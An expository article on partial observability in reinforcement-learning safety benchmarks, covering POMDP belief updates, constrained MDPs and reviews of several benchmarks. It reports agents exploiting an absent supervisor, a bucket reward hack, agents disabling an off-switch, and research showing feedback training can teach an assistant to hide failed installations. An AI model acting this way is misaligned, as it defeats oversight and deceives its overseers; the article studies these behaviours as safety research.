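# Partial observability in reinforcement learning safety benchmarks

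## What full and partial observability mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent acts in an environment (a maze, a simulated robot arm, a web browser), the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. An agent trained this way may do damage while pursuing reward, so researchers have built safety benchmarks. These are standard environments, often small and artificial, in which an agent can do some defined kind of harm and the experimenter records how often it does.

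In many of these benchmarks, the agent receives a complete description of the environment at every step, which is called full observability. Under partial observability, the agent's observations leave out part of the situation, as when a household robot's camera cannot see round a corner. An agent can easily follow a rule such as "never step on the hazard" if it knows where it is, but otherwise it has to guess, remember or go and look.

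### A corridor with a hazard

The usual model for the fully observable case is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes earlier rewards count for more than later ones. The agent's return is $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the agent tries to maximise the expected value of this return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

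The same paper contains a corridor of four cells, and with a lower row added it makes a convenient picture for everything that follows. (In the original the star marks the goal. In this version it is only a landmark.)

| Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (star) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| wall | hazard | wall | goal |

The agent can move north, south, east or west. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent in the opposite direction. If a wall is in the way, the agent stays put. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. A run ends when the agent enters the hazard or the goal.

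An agent that receives its cell number can do this easily by going east to cell 4 and then south. A failed step east moves the agent west, never south, so no slip on this route can end in the hazard, and the chance of harm is zero.

Under the Markov property, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. A policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, can therefore be a table that maps states to actions. The property also requires the state to include everything that affects what happens next. If the hazard moved, the state would have to include its position as well as the agent's.

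A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, keeps all of this and adds a set of observations and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$. The underlying process is still an MDP, but the agent receives $o$ instead of the state. Suppose that in the corridor the agent can recognise the star, the hazard and the goal when it is standing on them, but cells 1, 2 and 4 all give the same observation, "plain".

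Single observations do not have the Markov property. Going south from a plain cell achieves nothing if the agent is in cell 1, leads into the hazard from cell 2 and reaches the goal from cell 4. The outcome depends on which plain cell the agent is in, and earlier observations help identify it.

### Memory and belief

A memoryless policy chooses the action from the current observation alone. In the corridor, a policy that always goes east when it observes "plain" never goes south, so it never reaches the goal. If the policy always goes south instead and the agent starts in one of the three plain cells at random, a third of the runs end at the goal, a third end in the hazard and a third get stuck in cell 1. Choosing randomly between east and south gets the agent out of cell 1, but the policy must then go south from cell 2 with the same probability as from cell 4, so no memoryless policy reaches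 the goal without some risk of harm.

*Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, gives a similar example without a hazard. An agent going from an office to a printer passes two places that both look like "hall" but call for opposite moves. Any memoryless policy without randomness takes infinitely many steps on average. The best random one goes east with probability about 0.6 and west with probability about 0.4. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method. They conclude that an agent needs memory of past actions and observations to do well across a wide range of environments.

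What there is to remember is the history, the full list of observations and actions so far, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. It gets longer at every step. A belief condenses it into a probability distribution over the states: $b(s)$ is the probability that the environment is in state $s$, given everything the agent has observed and done. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

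$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum is the total probability of reaching $s'$ from all the states the agent may have been in before. The factor in front of it is the probability of getting the agent's actual observation in $s'$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an agent starts with probability 1/3 on each plain cell, moves east and observes "plain". After the move but before the observation, the probabilities for cells 1 to 4 are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. Cell 3 has a star, so observing "plain" rules it out, and rescaling the rest gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After the agent moves east and observes "plain" again, the probabilities are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. Cell 4 is now by far the most likely position, but a move south would still end in the hazard about 15 per cent of the time.

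The agent can do better by waiting for the landmark. Suppose it has just seen the star, so it is certainly in cell 3. It goes east and observes "plain", so it is in cell 4 with probability 0.9 or, if it slipped, in cell 2 with probability 0.1. Going south now carries a 9 per cent risk. If it instead goes east again and observes "plain" again, the update formula gives cell 2 a probability of zero, because a step east from there would have led either to the star or back to cell 1. The probability is now 0.988 for cell 4 and 0.012 for cell 1, where a move south only bumps into the wall, so the agent can go south with no risk.

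For a rule like "never enter the hazard", then, the exact probabilities matter less than which states have a probability above zero. This set of states is the belief support, and much of the work on safety under partial observability tracks only that. The extra step east was useful for the information it gave, but it was still an ordinary move. The POMDP model has no separate category for actions that gather information. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra consider this an important feature of the approach, since in general every action both changes the world and yields information.

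An agent that computes its belief correctly needs no other memory, because no further detail about the past would improve its knowledge of the current state. But the formula requires $T$ and $O$, which a learning agent usually does not have. Such agents often use a window of recent observations and actions instead, or a neural network with some memory. Planning over beliefs also takes far more computation than planning over states, because even six cells allow infinitely many beliefs.

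### Limits on cost

So far nothing in the corridor's reward marks the hazard as bad, except that the run ends there without paying. A designer could subtract a penalty, but would then have to decide how much reward one accident is worth. The constrained MDP avoids that by keeping a separate cost $c(s,a)$, here 1 for entering the hazard, and putting a limit $d$ on it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

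In a constrained MDP, the policy $\pi$ maps states to actions. A constrained POMDP has the same formula, but its policy maps histories (or beliefs) to actions.

Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, put numbers on the difference. Their agent crosses a 7×7 grid with unsafe cells, under a cost limit of 0.692. It receives the reward and the cost but not its position, only one of five labels such as "edge" or "near-hazard", and one time in ten the label comes at random. With full sight the best policy earns a return of 4.162 at a cost of 0.692. With the labels alone, a planner that knows the rules of the grid and keeps a full belief earns 3.426 at a cost of 0.684. Both are within the limit, so limited sight costs about 18 per cent of the return and no additional harm. (The planner for the partial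 case is approximate, so the true price may be slightly lower.)

Agents with short memories do worse. Zaccaria and colleagues also trained policies that use only the last few labels and actions, and averaged the results over 10,000 rounds of training. With only the current label, the return was 1.599 and the cost exceeded the limit by 0.682, roughly twice what the constraint allows. With the last five labels and the four actions between them, the return rose to 3.329, close to the planner's, but the cost still exceeded the limit by 0.237. On this one small grid, hidden state was harmful because the policies lacked memory, and adding memory restored the return sooner than it restored safety.

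The limit in the formula is weaker than it may look, because it applies to the average cost expected at the start. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) show this in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* with a rover choosing between two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50 per cent chance of rocks, which would damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks, and the limit on expected cost is 5. A sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time reports rocks in tunnel A, so the expected cost of entering it is now 8. The optimal policy still enters, because the expected cost would have been 2 if the sensor had reported no rocks, both reports were equally likely beforehand, and the average of 8 and 2 is within the limit of 5.

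Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction" and attribute it to how the problem is posed, regardless of the algorithm used to solve it. They propose applying the limit again at every belief the agent can reach. This would rule out accidents the agent could foresee but still allow those caused by genuine uncertainty.

### What a safety benchmark measures

A benchmark usually reports the return and some measure of harm, which can be the accumulated cost or a count of safety violations. Violations are events that the benchmark defines as unsafe, such as entering a hazard cell or exceeding the cost limit. An agent can satisfy a constraint on expected cost and still commit violations. Without discounting, a limit of 0.1 on expected cost in the corridor allows one run in ten to end in the hazard. Results also depend on whether the count includes accidents during training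 or only those under the finished policy.

Another measure is the performance function. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of small test environments, describes it as a second reward function that captures what the designers want and that the agent never receives. When the performance function is identical to the reward, the paper calls the task a robustness problem, because the agent has the right objective but has to achieve it under difficult conditions. When the two differ, the paper calls it a specification problem. The corridor would be a specification problem if the reward function rewarded reaching the goal and ignored the hazard, while the performance function subtracted 5 for every accident.

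A performance score mixes success at the task with safety. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing, and so does no harm, may score lower than one that reaches the goal dangerously. A low score alone does not show whether the agent did nothing or reached the goal dangerously.

### Four kinds of hidden information

"Observable" can refer to different things and different observers. Safety research deals with at least four cases, and a remedy for one often does not help with another.

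The state may be hidden from the agent. This is the POMDP proper, the corridor with its plain cells, and memory and exploration help.

An agent can know exactly which cell it is in but never receive the cost signal for being there. The nearest published example is an environment by Leike and colleagues with a tile that brings a punishment of 30 points only when a supervisor is present, which is the case in half of the episodes. The agent can observe whether the supervisor is present, so the state is not hidden from it. When the supervisor is absent, the performance function still subtracts the 30 points, but the agent receives no punishment. (Strictly, this mixes a hidden cost with a hidden performance function. In a pure case, the experimenter would log a declared cost and withhold it from the agent.) The reverse is true in the grid of Zaccaria and colleagues, where the agent receives every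 cost but does not know its position.

The performance function may be hidden from the agent, and in a specification problem this is deliberate. Even an agent that knows the exact state of the grid does not know what the designers want, because the state does not include that information. The agent needs another source, such as human feedback.

Finally, the agent's behaviour may be hidden from the supervisor. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare segments of the agent's behaviour and training favours the ones they prefer. In the paper's model, the agent observes the whole state, while the human sees only observations and judges the behaviour by the return that seems likely from them. In one example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. A clean log could mean that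 the assistant left the system alone or that it hid a failed installation. If the human judges clean logs favourably, training teaches the assistant to hide failures.

Lang and colleagues prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that is optimal by this feedback but falls short of the true optimum shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the human overestimates the results more than under the best policy. In overjustification, the agent gives up some true reward to make a good impression. Better sensors or more memory for the agent would not help, because the agent already has the full state and the person giving the feedback lacks information.

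An environment can be fully observable in one sense and not in another, so anyone who claims that a method "works under full observability" has to specify whose view they mean. The six-cell corridor shows how much the agent's own view can matter. The risk-free policy needed the cell number, and no memoryless policy could match it on plain cells. An agent with memory got the risk back down to zero but took some extra steps. In benchmarks, which are larger, it is seldom as easy to work out when a safety result obtained under full observability still holds under partial observability.

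## What agents can see in the main safety benchmarks

To tell whether a benchmark is fully observable, one has to compare what the environment tracks with what the agent observes at each step. Papers do not always make this comparison, and at least one benchmark appears to be mislabeled.

### AI Safety Gridworlds

"AI Safety Gridworlds" (Leike et al., 2017) covers eight safety problems, including avoiding side effects and exploring safely. Each environment is a grid of at most 10×10 cells, and the agent moves one cell at a time for up to 100 steps. At every step it receives a matrix with a number for each cell, so it sees the whole grid, including parts that a robot in the same position could not see.

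An agent with a view like this seldom needs memory, and the two that Leike and colleagues trained had almost none. They used two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, each with a small feed-forward network, which computes its output from the current input alone. Rainbow received two successive transitions together, which gave it a very short memory.

Where the matrix might have left something out, the designers often supplied it separately. In the whisky and gold environment, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points, after which most of its moves are random. This change is internal to the agent, so the environment also reports whether it has drunk. In the absent-supervisor environment, one tile brings a punishment only when the supervisor is present. The environment reports the supervisor's presence both in the observation and as a separate signal. Both trained agents learned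 to take the forbidden short cut when the supervisor was away. Leike and colleagues also mention a different design by Stuart Armstrong, in which the supervisor lacks information because it sees only part of the grid and the agent can block its view.

Island navigation gives the agent the most information of all the environments. A robot has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water, which would break it. Besides the map, the agent receives its distance to the nearest water, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, and it should keep this number above zero from the start of training. For a robot on a real beach, estimating that distance would be a large part of the problem. Even with this information, both agents stepped into the water more than 100 times before they solved the task. Their algorithms had no mechanism for treating the distance as a constraint and did not use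 it.

Something similar happened in the lava world, where the agents trained on a grid with a bridge across a lake of lava and were then tested with the bridge moved by one cell. The matrix they observed included the bridge's new position, but the average returns were −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C, and some agents ran straight at the lava. Limited observation cannot explain these accidents, because the agents had the information and had not learned to use it.

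AI Safety Gridworlds (Leike et al., 2017) describes only one of its environments, friend or foe, as partially observable. The agent enters one of three rooms, each with two boxes, and has to pick the box with the reward. A friend places the reward in one room, a foe places it in another, and in the third it is placed at random. The friend and the foe both predict the agent's next choice from its earlier ones. The friend puts the reward in the box it expects the agent to pick, and the foe puts it in the other. The agent can see the room but not the running prediction, which the environment keeps from one episode to the next.

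In the foe's room a memoryless agent should choose at random, and A2C nearly did. Rainbow instead kept walking into a wall until one of the random moves that its training procedure adds for exploration sent it left or right. This worked reasonably well until the procedure phased those moves out.

The tomato environment is a less obvious exception. The agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, each tomato has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step, and the reward depends on how many look watered. The agent can also step into a cell with a bucket, which covers its head and makes every tomato look watered. The performance function counts only the tomatoes that are actually watered. Leike and colleagues do not list this environment as partially observable, but by the definition used here it is, at least while the agent has the bucket on, because dry and watered tomatoes then look the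 same. Unusually, the agent causes this loss of information itself and earns the maximum reward for it. Both agents learned to use the bucket.

### The "Partially Observed" column

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) compares its own benchmark, a set of safety tasks in the video game Doom, with seven others. The table below lists whether the paper marks each benchmark as partially observed and as vision-based. "No / yes" is a split mark in the original.

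| Benchmark | What the agent controls | Vision input | Partially observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds | a figure on a small grid | no | no |
| Safe-Control-Gym | a cart with a pole, or a quadrotor | no | no |
| Safe MAMuJoCo | simulated robots shared among several agents | no | no |
| MetaDrive | a simulated car | yes | no / yes |
| CARLA | a simulated car | yes | yes |
| Safety Gym | a robot among obstacles | no | no |
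| Safety-Gymnasium | robots among obstacles, with more tasks | yes | no / yes |
| HASARD | a character in Doom | yes | yes |

In the last two columns, every benchmark without images has a "no" for partial observation, and every benchmark with images has a "yes" or a split mark. This is a sensible rule of thumb, since a camera cannot see round corners. In HASARD, for example, the agent receives a 160×120-pixel first-person image with a 90-degree field of view, so it cannot see anything behind it and the "yes" is correct. But a benchmark without images can also hide part of the state.

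There are other reasons to check the partial observability column in Tomilin and colleagues' comparison against the original papers. Its "no" for AI Safety Gridworlds doesn't account for the friend or foe environment. The same comparison marks the gridworlds as not stochastic, although the supervisor appears and the tomatoes dry out at random. Tomilin and colleagues also write that Safety Gym runs on pycolab, the grid engine behind AI Safety Gridworlds, but it runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Their formal definitions are slightly inconsistent too, since they define HASARD as a constrained POMDP and then write the policy as a function of the state, which the agent never receives. None of this affects their experiments.

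### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym is the most doubtful entry. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) introduced it as a suite of 18 environments with safety constraints and nine without. A simulated robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. Depending on the environment, it incurs a cost for entering hazard areas, pressing the wrong button or touching fragile vases, fixed pillars or moving objects called gremlins. Each episode has a new random layout, so the agent cannot memorise a safe route.

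The robot perceives all this through sensors. Some measure its own movement and joint positions, and a compass can point to the goal. The robot detects objects around it with a form of lidar, and each lidar sensor registers only one kind of object. Real lidar measures distances with laser light. By default, Safety Gym uses "pseudo-lidar", in which the simulator goes through its list of objects and computes values for a set of bins around the robot.

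Pseudo-lidar is in some respects better than real sight. Hazards and vases have separate sensors, so the robot never has to tell them apart. The simulator also doesn't trace rays for pseudo-lidar, so a pillar doesn't necessarily hide a gremlin behind it.

But the readings still contain less information than the state. MuJoCo tracks the exact position and motion of every object, whereas a bin gives only a coarse summary of what lies in one direction, so its single number cannot give the exact positions of two vases. The missing information matters more with gremlins, because the lidar shows where a gremlin is at that moment but not where it is going, and the robot's velocity sensor measures only the robot's own speed. Ray and colleagues note that the agent has to stay out of the gremlins' path. The agent cannot know that path from a single reading because, as with the plain cells in the corridor,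 two situations that call for opposite moves can look the same, here a gremlin moving left and a gremlin moving right.

So the "no" is hard to defend for the environments with gremlins. Where all the dangers are fixed areas on the floor, the missing information matters less, and how much less depends on how fine the bins are and how crowded the floor is. Users can also add and remove sensors, so a single label for the whole suite does not mean much.

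Ray and colleagues nevertheless set up the problem as a constrained MDP, and their baseline agents used feed-forward networks. (They do recommend methods with memory for future work, but for a different reason: an agent that keeps no record of its accidents must keep having them to learn from them.) Because these agents had no memory, their scores are difficult to interpret. Ray and colleagues scaled the scores so that PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, has a return of 1 and an excess cost of 1. Averaged over the 18 environments, the algorithm that kept closest to the cost limit had an excess cost of only 0.018, but its return was 0.331, about a third of PPO's.

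Some of that loss must come from caution itself, and some may come from not knowing where the gremlins were heading, which would force a cautious agent to keep further away than necessary. All the agents had the same kind of sensors, so the results cannot separate the two effects. Separating them would require a full-state agent tested on the same floors with the same cost limit.

Safety-Gymnasium extends Safety Gym with more tasks, more robots and scenarios for several agents. Tomilin and colleagues mark it both "yes" and "no" for partial observability, presumably because some of its tasks use a camera and others use only sensors. If the sensor tasks keep Safety Gym's lidar, the "no" has the same weakness as before. The camera tasks hide more, but perhaps not much more that matters. According to Tomilin and colleagues, their hazards stand still or move along fixed paths, and nothing moves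 vertically. An agent that remembered a few frames could probably recover much of what a single picture leaves out.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) aims to address a different weakness of earlier tests, which had small levels made by hand. It puts the agent on a board that follows Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies according to the state of its eight neighbours. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or for removing red ones. It earns nothing for green patterns, and damage to them counts as a side effect. The test levels measure 26×26 cells and wrap round, so an agent that leaves on the right comes back on the left.

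In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents on SafeLife levels with a 25×25-cell view centred on the agent. On a 26×26 board, this view would leave out one row and one column (51 of 676 cells), all at the greatest distance from the agent. Effects in the Game of Life spread by at most one cell per step, so a pattern in those cells would need about a dozen steps to affect anything near the agent. For most purposes, this view would be as good as full observability. On a much larger board, it would leave out most of the state.

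The agent in the original experiments mainly lacked memory. Wainwright and Eckersley's baseline network kept nothing from one step to the next, and on levels where the only task was to find the exit, it easily got caught in loops in front of obstacles. They attributed this to the missing memory, which is slightly puzzling if the agent could see the whole board, since an MDP always has an optimal policy that needs no memory. Either the network had not learned that policy or its input lacked something relevant, and the experiment does not show which.

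In one case the missing information is easier to identify. Wainwright and Eckersley also trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting condition. An agent that receives only the current board cannot tell which cells have changed, so its reward now depends on a starting board that it would have to remember. The designers added a safety measure and, probably without intending it, made the task partially observable for a memoryless agent. (On levels with cells that produce new life at random, the penalty worked very badly. Wainwright and Eckersley blame its apparent randomness, and the forgotten starting board may have contributed to that.)

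Turner and colleagues list how SafeLife goes beyond the 2017 gridworlds: billions of states instead of dozens, random events, randomly generated levels, many opportunities for side effects, and consequences that unfold over time. The list does not include what the agent can see. An environment can become much more complex while the agent still sees nearly all of its state.

### Why designers show the agent everything

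Leike and colleagues say that their small grids make the learning problem very simple and reduce confounding factors in experiments. These are reasons for simplicity in general, but full observability is part of what makes the grids simple.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) study whether a language model moving through a grid is really pursuing the goal square. They defend full observability, giving three reasons for showing the model the whole grid.

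One advantage of full observability is that researchers can compute the optimal policy with standard methods and compare the agent's moves with it. Here the optimal policy is the shortest path, which an ordinary search algorithm can find. With hidden state, the agent should be compared with the best policy given what it could know, which is much harder to compute. Friend or foe is a small example of this difficulty. Leike and colleagues plotted the best attainable score beside the learning curves for their other robustness environments, but for friend or foe they plotted the score of the best fixed policy instead, to be fair to agents without memory.

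Full observability also rules out some other explanations for a bad move. An agent with a limited view may go the wrong way because it has forgotten something, updated its belief badly, or chosen to explore. In one experiment, Arghal and colleagues put a key in a grid with no door, where it served no purpose, and the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of the runs. The agent could see the whole grid, so the key was a real distraction. If part of the grid had been hidden, picking up the key could have been a reasonable precaution, since there might have been a locked door further on. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

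Their third reason is that language-model agents do badly in partially observable grids, where they tend to retrace their steps needlessly. If an agent failed there, the experimenter would not know whether it was not pursuing the goal or could not find its way. This is a good argument for a study of what goal an agent is pursuing, but it is less satisfactory for predicting behaviour outside the laboratory, because it excludes the conditions in which the agents are known to struggle.

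Leike and colleagues describe their environments as minimal safety checks, arguing that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a tiny grid is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated world. They acknowledge that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none, and that simple gridworlds "overlook all the problems that arise due to complexity of challenging tasks". They wanted to move on to richer environments, such as 3D worlds with physics.

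An agent that fails a safety test under full observability may still behave well when it can see less. In the absent-supervisor environment, the agent cheats because it can tell when nobody is watching. If it could not tell, it would lose 15 points on average by crossing the forbidden tile, half of the 30-point punishment. A detour, at one point per step, would probably lose fewer points on such a small grid, and in that case an ordinary reward-maximising agent would take it every time. Leike and colleagues suggest a similar remedy when they mention the panopticon, a prison designed so that the inmates always feel watched. Whether hiding information makes an agent more dangerous depends on what is hidden, and hiding a hazard is usually much worse than hiding whether a supervisor is present.

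### Whole-grid tests in 2026

Researchers still use tests of this kind. Arghal and colleagues use GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as their agent. It receives the complete grid as text, with exactly one token (the unit in which a language model reads) for each cell, so it clearly gets the full state. The grids range from 7×7 to 15×15, and the largest are bigger than any in the 2017 suite.

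The model did not make full use of what it could see. On the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7 per cent on the largest. To find out why, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts what is in each cell from the model's internal activity. The recovered map was right for roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the cells. It placed the agent and the goal within about two cells of their true positions but was poor on walls. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the recovered map.

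One interpretation is that the model received the full grid but acted on an imprecise internal representation of it. If so, the agent still had some of the uncertainty that full observability was supposed to remove. The evidence is suggestive at best. The probe makes mistakes, and the model's moves matched the real grid slightly better overall than the one the probe recovered. When the researchers altered the internal activity at a single layer, in the places where they had read off the grid, the model's choices did not change. The result is still a useful warning that an agent can be given the full state without knowing all of it, particularly when it reads the state as a long string of text.

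*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) draws more directly on the 2017 suite. It proposes a way to train agents that do not resist changes to their goals. The agent can refuse any change at no cost. Training rewards each action according to how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. As a result, the agent gains nothing by preventing a change.

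One of Hudson's tests extends the off-switch environment of Leike and colleagues. In the original, the agent has to cross a tile that has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode, but it can disable the tile by making a detour to press a button. A2C learned to press the button. Hudson's version has two kinds of interruption tile, one for an approved shutdown channel and one for an unapproved channel, each with its own button. The agent should disable only the unapproved tile. Agents trained with the new method did this most of the time, while agents trained with four other methods, including one with a hard-coded rule to accept all approved changes, almost never did.

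It is less certain what these agents saw. Hudson presents the theory in terms of MDPs, which suggests that the agents received the whole grid, but the main account of the experiments describes the layouts and training methods, not the network's input. In a second test, the agent picks fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggers a change of goal. Agents with a large reward for this change often ignored a ripe fruit next to them and went after supervised fruit elsewhere, so they seem to have known about more than the neighbouring cells.

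The off-switch test depends on this kind of knowledge, because an agent can disable the unapproved channel and leave the approved one alone only if it can tell them apart and knows which button controls each. If that information were hidden, the agent would first have to learn it, possibly by pressing a button.

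## What full observability removes from exploration and planning

An agent that receives the complete state at every step does not need memory. It does not have to infer where it is, so it never has a reason to give up reward to gain information, and it never has to act safely while unsure what the danger is. A fully observable benchmark therefore tests none of these abilities. This section considers only cases where the agent, not the human supervisor, lacks information.

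### A hidden hazard

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent can reach its goal by two routes. The long route always returns 30. The short route returns 46 when it is clear, but in half of the episodes a hazard blocks it, and an agent that enters it then gets −50 and commits a safety violation. Before choosing, the agent may look down the short route any number of times. Each look subtracts 1 from its return and reads "safe" or "warning", which is right 85 per cent of the time, independently of the other readings.

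With full observability, the problem is trivial. The agent takes the short route when it is clear and the long one otherwise, averaging 0.5 × 46 + 0.5 × 30 = 38 points with no violations. It never looks, because looking would lose a point and provide no new information.

Without full sight, the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the hazard is there. One "safe" reading changes this to

$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{safe}) = \frac{0.15 \times 0.5}{0.15 \times 0.5 + 0.85 \times 0.5} = 0.15$$

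After another "safe" reading, 0.15 takes the place of 0.5 as the earlier probability of a hazard, and 0.85 as the earlier probability of a clear route:

$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{safe, safe}) = \frac{0.15 \times 0.15}{0.15 \times 0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.85} = \frac{0.0225}{0.745} \approx 0.030$$

A third "safe" reading lowers the probability to about 0.0055. A "warning" at the start raises it to 0.85, and a "warning" after one "safe" returns it to 0.5 because the two readings cancel.

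If the hazard has probability $p$, the expected return of the short route is $46(1-p) - 50p = 46 - 96p$. This exceeds the long route's 30 only when $p$ is below 1/6, or about 0.167. A single "safe" reading lowers $p$ to 0.15, which raises the short route's expected return to 31.6. The agent gains 1.6 points in the half of episodes in which it reads "safe", or 0.8 on average, but looking lowers its return by 1 point, so it would do better to take the long route without looking.

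| Policy | Average return | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Full sight | 38 | 0 |
| Long route, no look | 30 | 0 |
| One look, then act on the likelier state | 29.8 | 7.5% |
| Short route after two "safe" looks, long route at the first warning | 33.4 | 1.1% |
| Short route after three "safe" looks, long route at the first warning | 32.9 | 0.17% |
| Best possible use of looks | 34.1 | 0.27% |

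With the two-look rule, the agent reads "safe" twice in 37.25 per cent of episodes and then takes the short route, worth 43.1. Otherwise it takes the long route. The average is 34.88 before deducting 1 point per look, and 33.38 after deducting for the 1.5 looks the agent needs on average. A third look prevents most of the remaining accidents but lowers the average after deductions.

The best policy keeps looking until "safe" readings outnumber warnings by three, when it takes the short route, or until warnings outnumber "safe" readings by two, when it takes the long one. This takes 3.4 looks on average. Most of the difference in score from full observability therefore comes from the penalty for looking, and less than half a point comes from choosing the wrong route.

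However many times the agent looks, it can't be certain that the short route is clear, because a hazard can always produce another false "safe". The belief support therefore still contains both states. In the corridor, by contrast, the star eventually let the agent rule out the dangerous cell. Under a strict rule never to enter the hazard, the agent in this example has to take the long route every time, and it scores 8 points less than it would with full sight. If the rule instead allows violations in 1 per cent of episodes, the best policy satisfies it, but the two-look policy still doesn't.

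If a source of error such as glare affects the sensor in the same way throughout an episode, the readings are not independent, and a second look only repeats the first. The two-look rule would then earn 29.3 with 7.5 per cent violations, and an agent that assumed independence would estimate its risk at only 3 per cent each time it took the short route.

### Why the policy has to depend on the past

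For a finite MDP with discounting and no fixed end, Kaelbling and colleagues cite a proof by Howard that some stationary policy, one fixed table from states to actions, is optimal from every starting state. Its value satisfies

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s') \Big]$$

The agent can choose one best action for each state and always take it, without memory or randomness. But if it has a fixed number of steps, the best action may depend on how many are left, as when it no longer has time to reach a distant reward.

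In a POMDP, the belief takes the place of the state:

$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid a,b)\,V^*(b_{a,o}) \Big]$$

Here $b_{a,o}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. A look loses one point in the first term. It can only raise the expected return through the second term, because the agent will choose better from the beliefs that follow the look than from its current one. Under full observability, the belief is already certain, so a look cannot change it and this gain is always zero.

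A memoryless agent cannot get the full gain either. In the hidden-hazard example, an agent that has only the latest reading cannot tell its first "safe" from its second. If it does not randomise, the best it can do is take the long route without looking, for a return of 30. It can earn 31.3, with violations in 3.3 per cent of episodes, if it takes the long route after a warning and, after each "safe", takes the short route with probability 0.4 and otherwise looks again. The best policy needs a running count of how many more "safe" readings than warnings it has had, which takes very little memory.

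Kaelbling and colleagues found the same structure in their tiger problem. An agent stands before two doors, one hiding a tiger (−100) and the other a reward (+10). It can listen, which gives a reward of −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time. With only one action left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90 per cent sure where the tiger is. With two actions left, it should listen first, whatever it believes, because opening a door resets the problem and what it knew no longer applies. Over a long run, the best rule is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the accuracy to 65 per cent, the required difference rose to five, so worse sensors required more memory. They also point out that the size of a problem can't be used to set an advance limit on the memory its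 best policy needs.

An agent that learns by copying an expert with full sight has an obvious difficulty here, since such an expert never looks.

### How much harder planning becomes

In the examples so far, the agent knew how often the hazard appears, how accurate a look is and what each outcome is worth. Even with this knowledge, finding the best policy can be very hard. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that a computer can find an optimal policy for a fully observed MDP in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This holds for a finite number of steps and for infinite runs judged by discounted or average cost. With partially observed states, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

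PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Nobody has proved that such problems need more than polynomial time, but most computer scientists expect they do. The result applies when the agent acts for a finite number of steps, the planner knows the rules, and the policy can depend on the whole history in any way.

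The tiger problem illustrates why partial observability makes planning hard. A four-step plan must specify an action for the start and for every sequence of one, two or three sounds the agent might hear. With two possible sounds at each step, that is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 choices, and with three possible actions there are $3^{15}$, or about 14 million, plans. With full observability, the planner only has to choose an action for each of the two states at each step, and it can make each choice separately by working backwards from the last step. A good POMDP planner discards most of the 14 million plans early, but in the worst case too many remain.

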